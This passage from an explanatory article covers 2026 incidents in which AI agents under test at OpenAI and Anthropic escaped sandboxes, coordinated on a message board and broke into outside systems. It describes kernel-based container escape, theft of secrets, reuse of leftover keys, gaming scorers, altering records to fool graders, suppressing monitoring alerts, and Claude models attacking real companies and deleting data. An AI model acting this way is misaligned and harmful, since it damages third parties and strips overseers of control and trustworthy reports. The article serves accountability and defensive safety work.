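KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems.

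### OpenAI's own research computers

That alert came from a separate series of intrusions on 19 July. Agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container, as in the SharedRoot attack on Claude Cowork, and then spread through the connected research systems. They gained administrator control of a cluster of machines and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The agents also changed the network in a way that could have exposed part of the research environment to the internet.

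In a related run, agents based on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down a misbehaving agent is therefore not enough if later agents can read the files it left behind.

OpenAI says these actions did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. The outside review covered 26 June to 13 July, so the public account of 19 July comes mainly from OpenAI.

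### Why sharing matters

For that review, OpenAI hosted three researchers for six days, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had coordinated the attack on the message board. According to Cybersecurity Dive's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents shared some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

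Separate sandboxes should have prevented this. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

Only about one agent gets out on average if the agents can't communicate, but if that agent can post its method, hundreds of others can use it. The real agents' chances of getting out are unknown, but the example shows why testing one agent in one sandbox can badly understate the risk of running many.

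The message board was what Lampson called a storage channel. An operator could close such channels by giving each agent a read-only view of the package service, or by giving each agent a separate copy and discarding it afterwards. The second option uses more storage and computing time, but it removes anything the agent leaves behind.

### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

Unsolved tasks gave the agents a reason to keep looking for a way out. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer.

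Training had encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had also sometimes accidentally rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received the reward.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions and thought Hugging Face might have them. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents seemed to focus more on how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Under either explanation, removing the answers from Hugging Face might not have ended the search.

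OpenAI argues that its public products are much safer than these test agents. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness from its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But instructions influence what an agent tries without limiting what it can reach, and one success may be enough if agents can share it.

### Anthropic's four incidents

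Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, it found a fourth, from January 2026. According to Anthropic's 9 September assessment, a broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises from the same outside partner. Claude had to retrieve a piece of secret text from a fictional target and was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But someone had misconfigured the environment and left the internet connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude did not have to break through a network barrier.

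| Model | What it reached | How it interpreted the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | It kept stating that the environment was simulated, despite strong evidence against this |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | It attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | It knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
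| An internal research model | It broke into unrelated third-party accounts | It thought it was using a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised it was not |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment |

A simple check before each run could have exposed the mistake by trying to open an outside website from inside the environment. If the site loaded, the run would not start. The exercises also never listed which systems the model was allowed to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with hints that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

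### Anthropic's verdict

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and called the behaviour misaligned. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, in which a model pursues a task even when this could cause harm.

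The best evidence comes from Anthropic's replays of parts of Mythos 5's transcript, which added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually kept attacking, and it stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued in most replays.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records to fool the automated grader. It says the attempts it observed did not change the logs its graders and monitors used, and that few seemed aimed at human reviewers.

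The finding on concealment doesn't make Claude's stated reasoning trustworthy. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning and concluded that the environment was simulated.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems, but 30% is far too high for an operator to rely on the model instead of a barrier.

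In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes this from the misconfigured exercises. The institute could not have removed internet access without changing the test, so it would have needed rules limiting which outside systems the model could contact.

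### Corrective measures

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and stopped all training and use of the main model involved. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two independent network barriers. The code is not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, although some tests can use a service that supplies stored copies of web content. These restrictions make some research less convenient, but they address the failure better than a stronger sandbox that still used Artifactory would.

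OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. If the monitor raises a severe alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The rule about pausing is probably the more important change, because staff received an alert in June and let the test continue.

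Anthropic has set security requirements for outside partners, hardened its test environments and added monitors that can block actions as they happen. Its tests suggest that these monitors would have caught the incidents reliably. It believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four, which seems right given how they began. It also agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period. This investigation is much broader than the review at OpenAI.

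Monitors also need protection from the agents. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### California's suit

State officials criticised OpenAI soon after the break-in. In August, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced that 15 states wanted an explanation. On 16 November, California sued the company under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws.

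The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignored or missed warning signs, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27.

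OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

Anthropic's incidents support OpenAI's point that the problem is not unique to one company, but they don't refute the charge that OpenAI missed warnings. OpenAI knew by 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory, and it resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. To its credit, it had repaired the flaws it knew about, but the agents needed only one that it didn't know about. The figure of 80 is harder to interpret, because a loss of control could mean anything from a brief forbidden connection to another break-in.

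California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The order would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties would, unless the court counts a very large number of violations.
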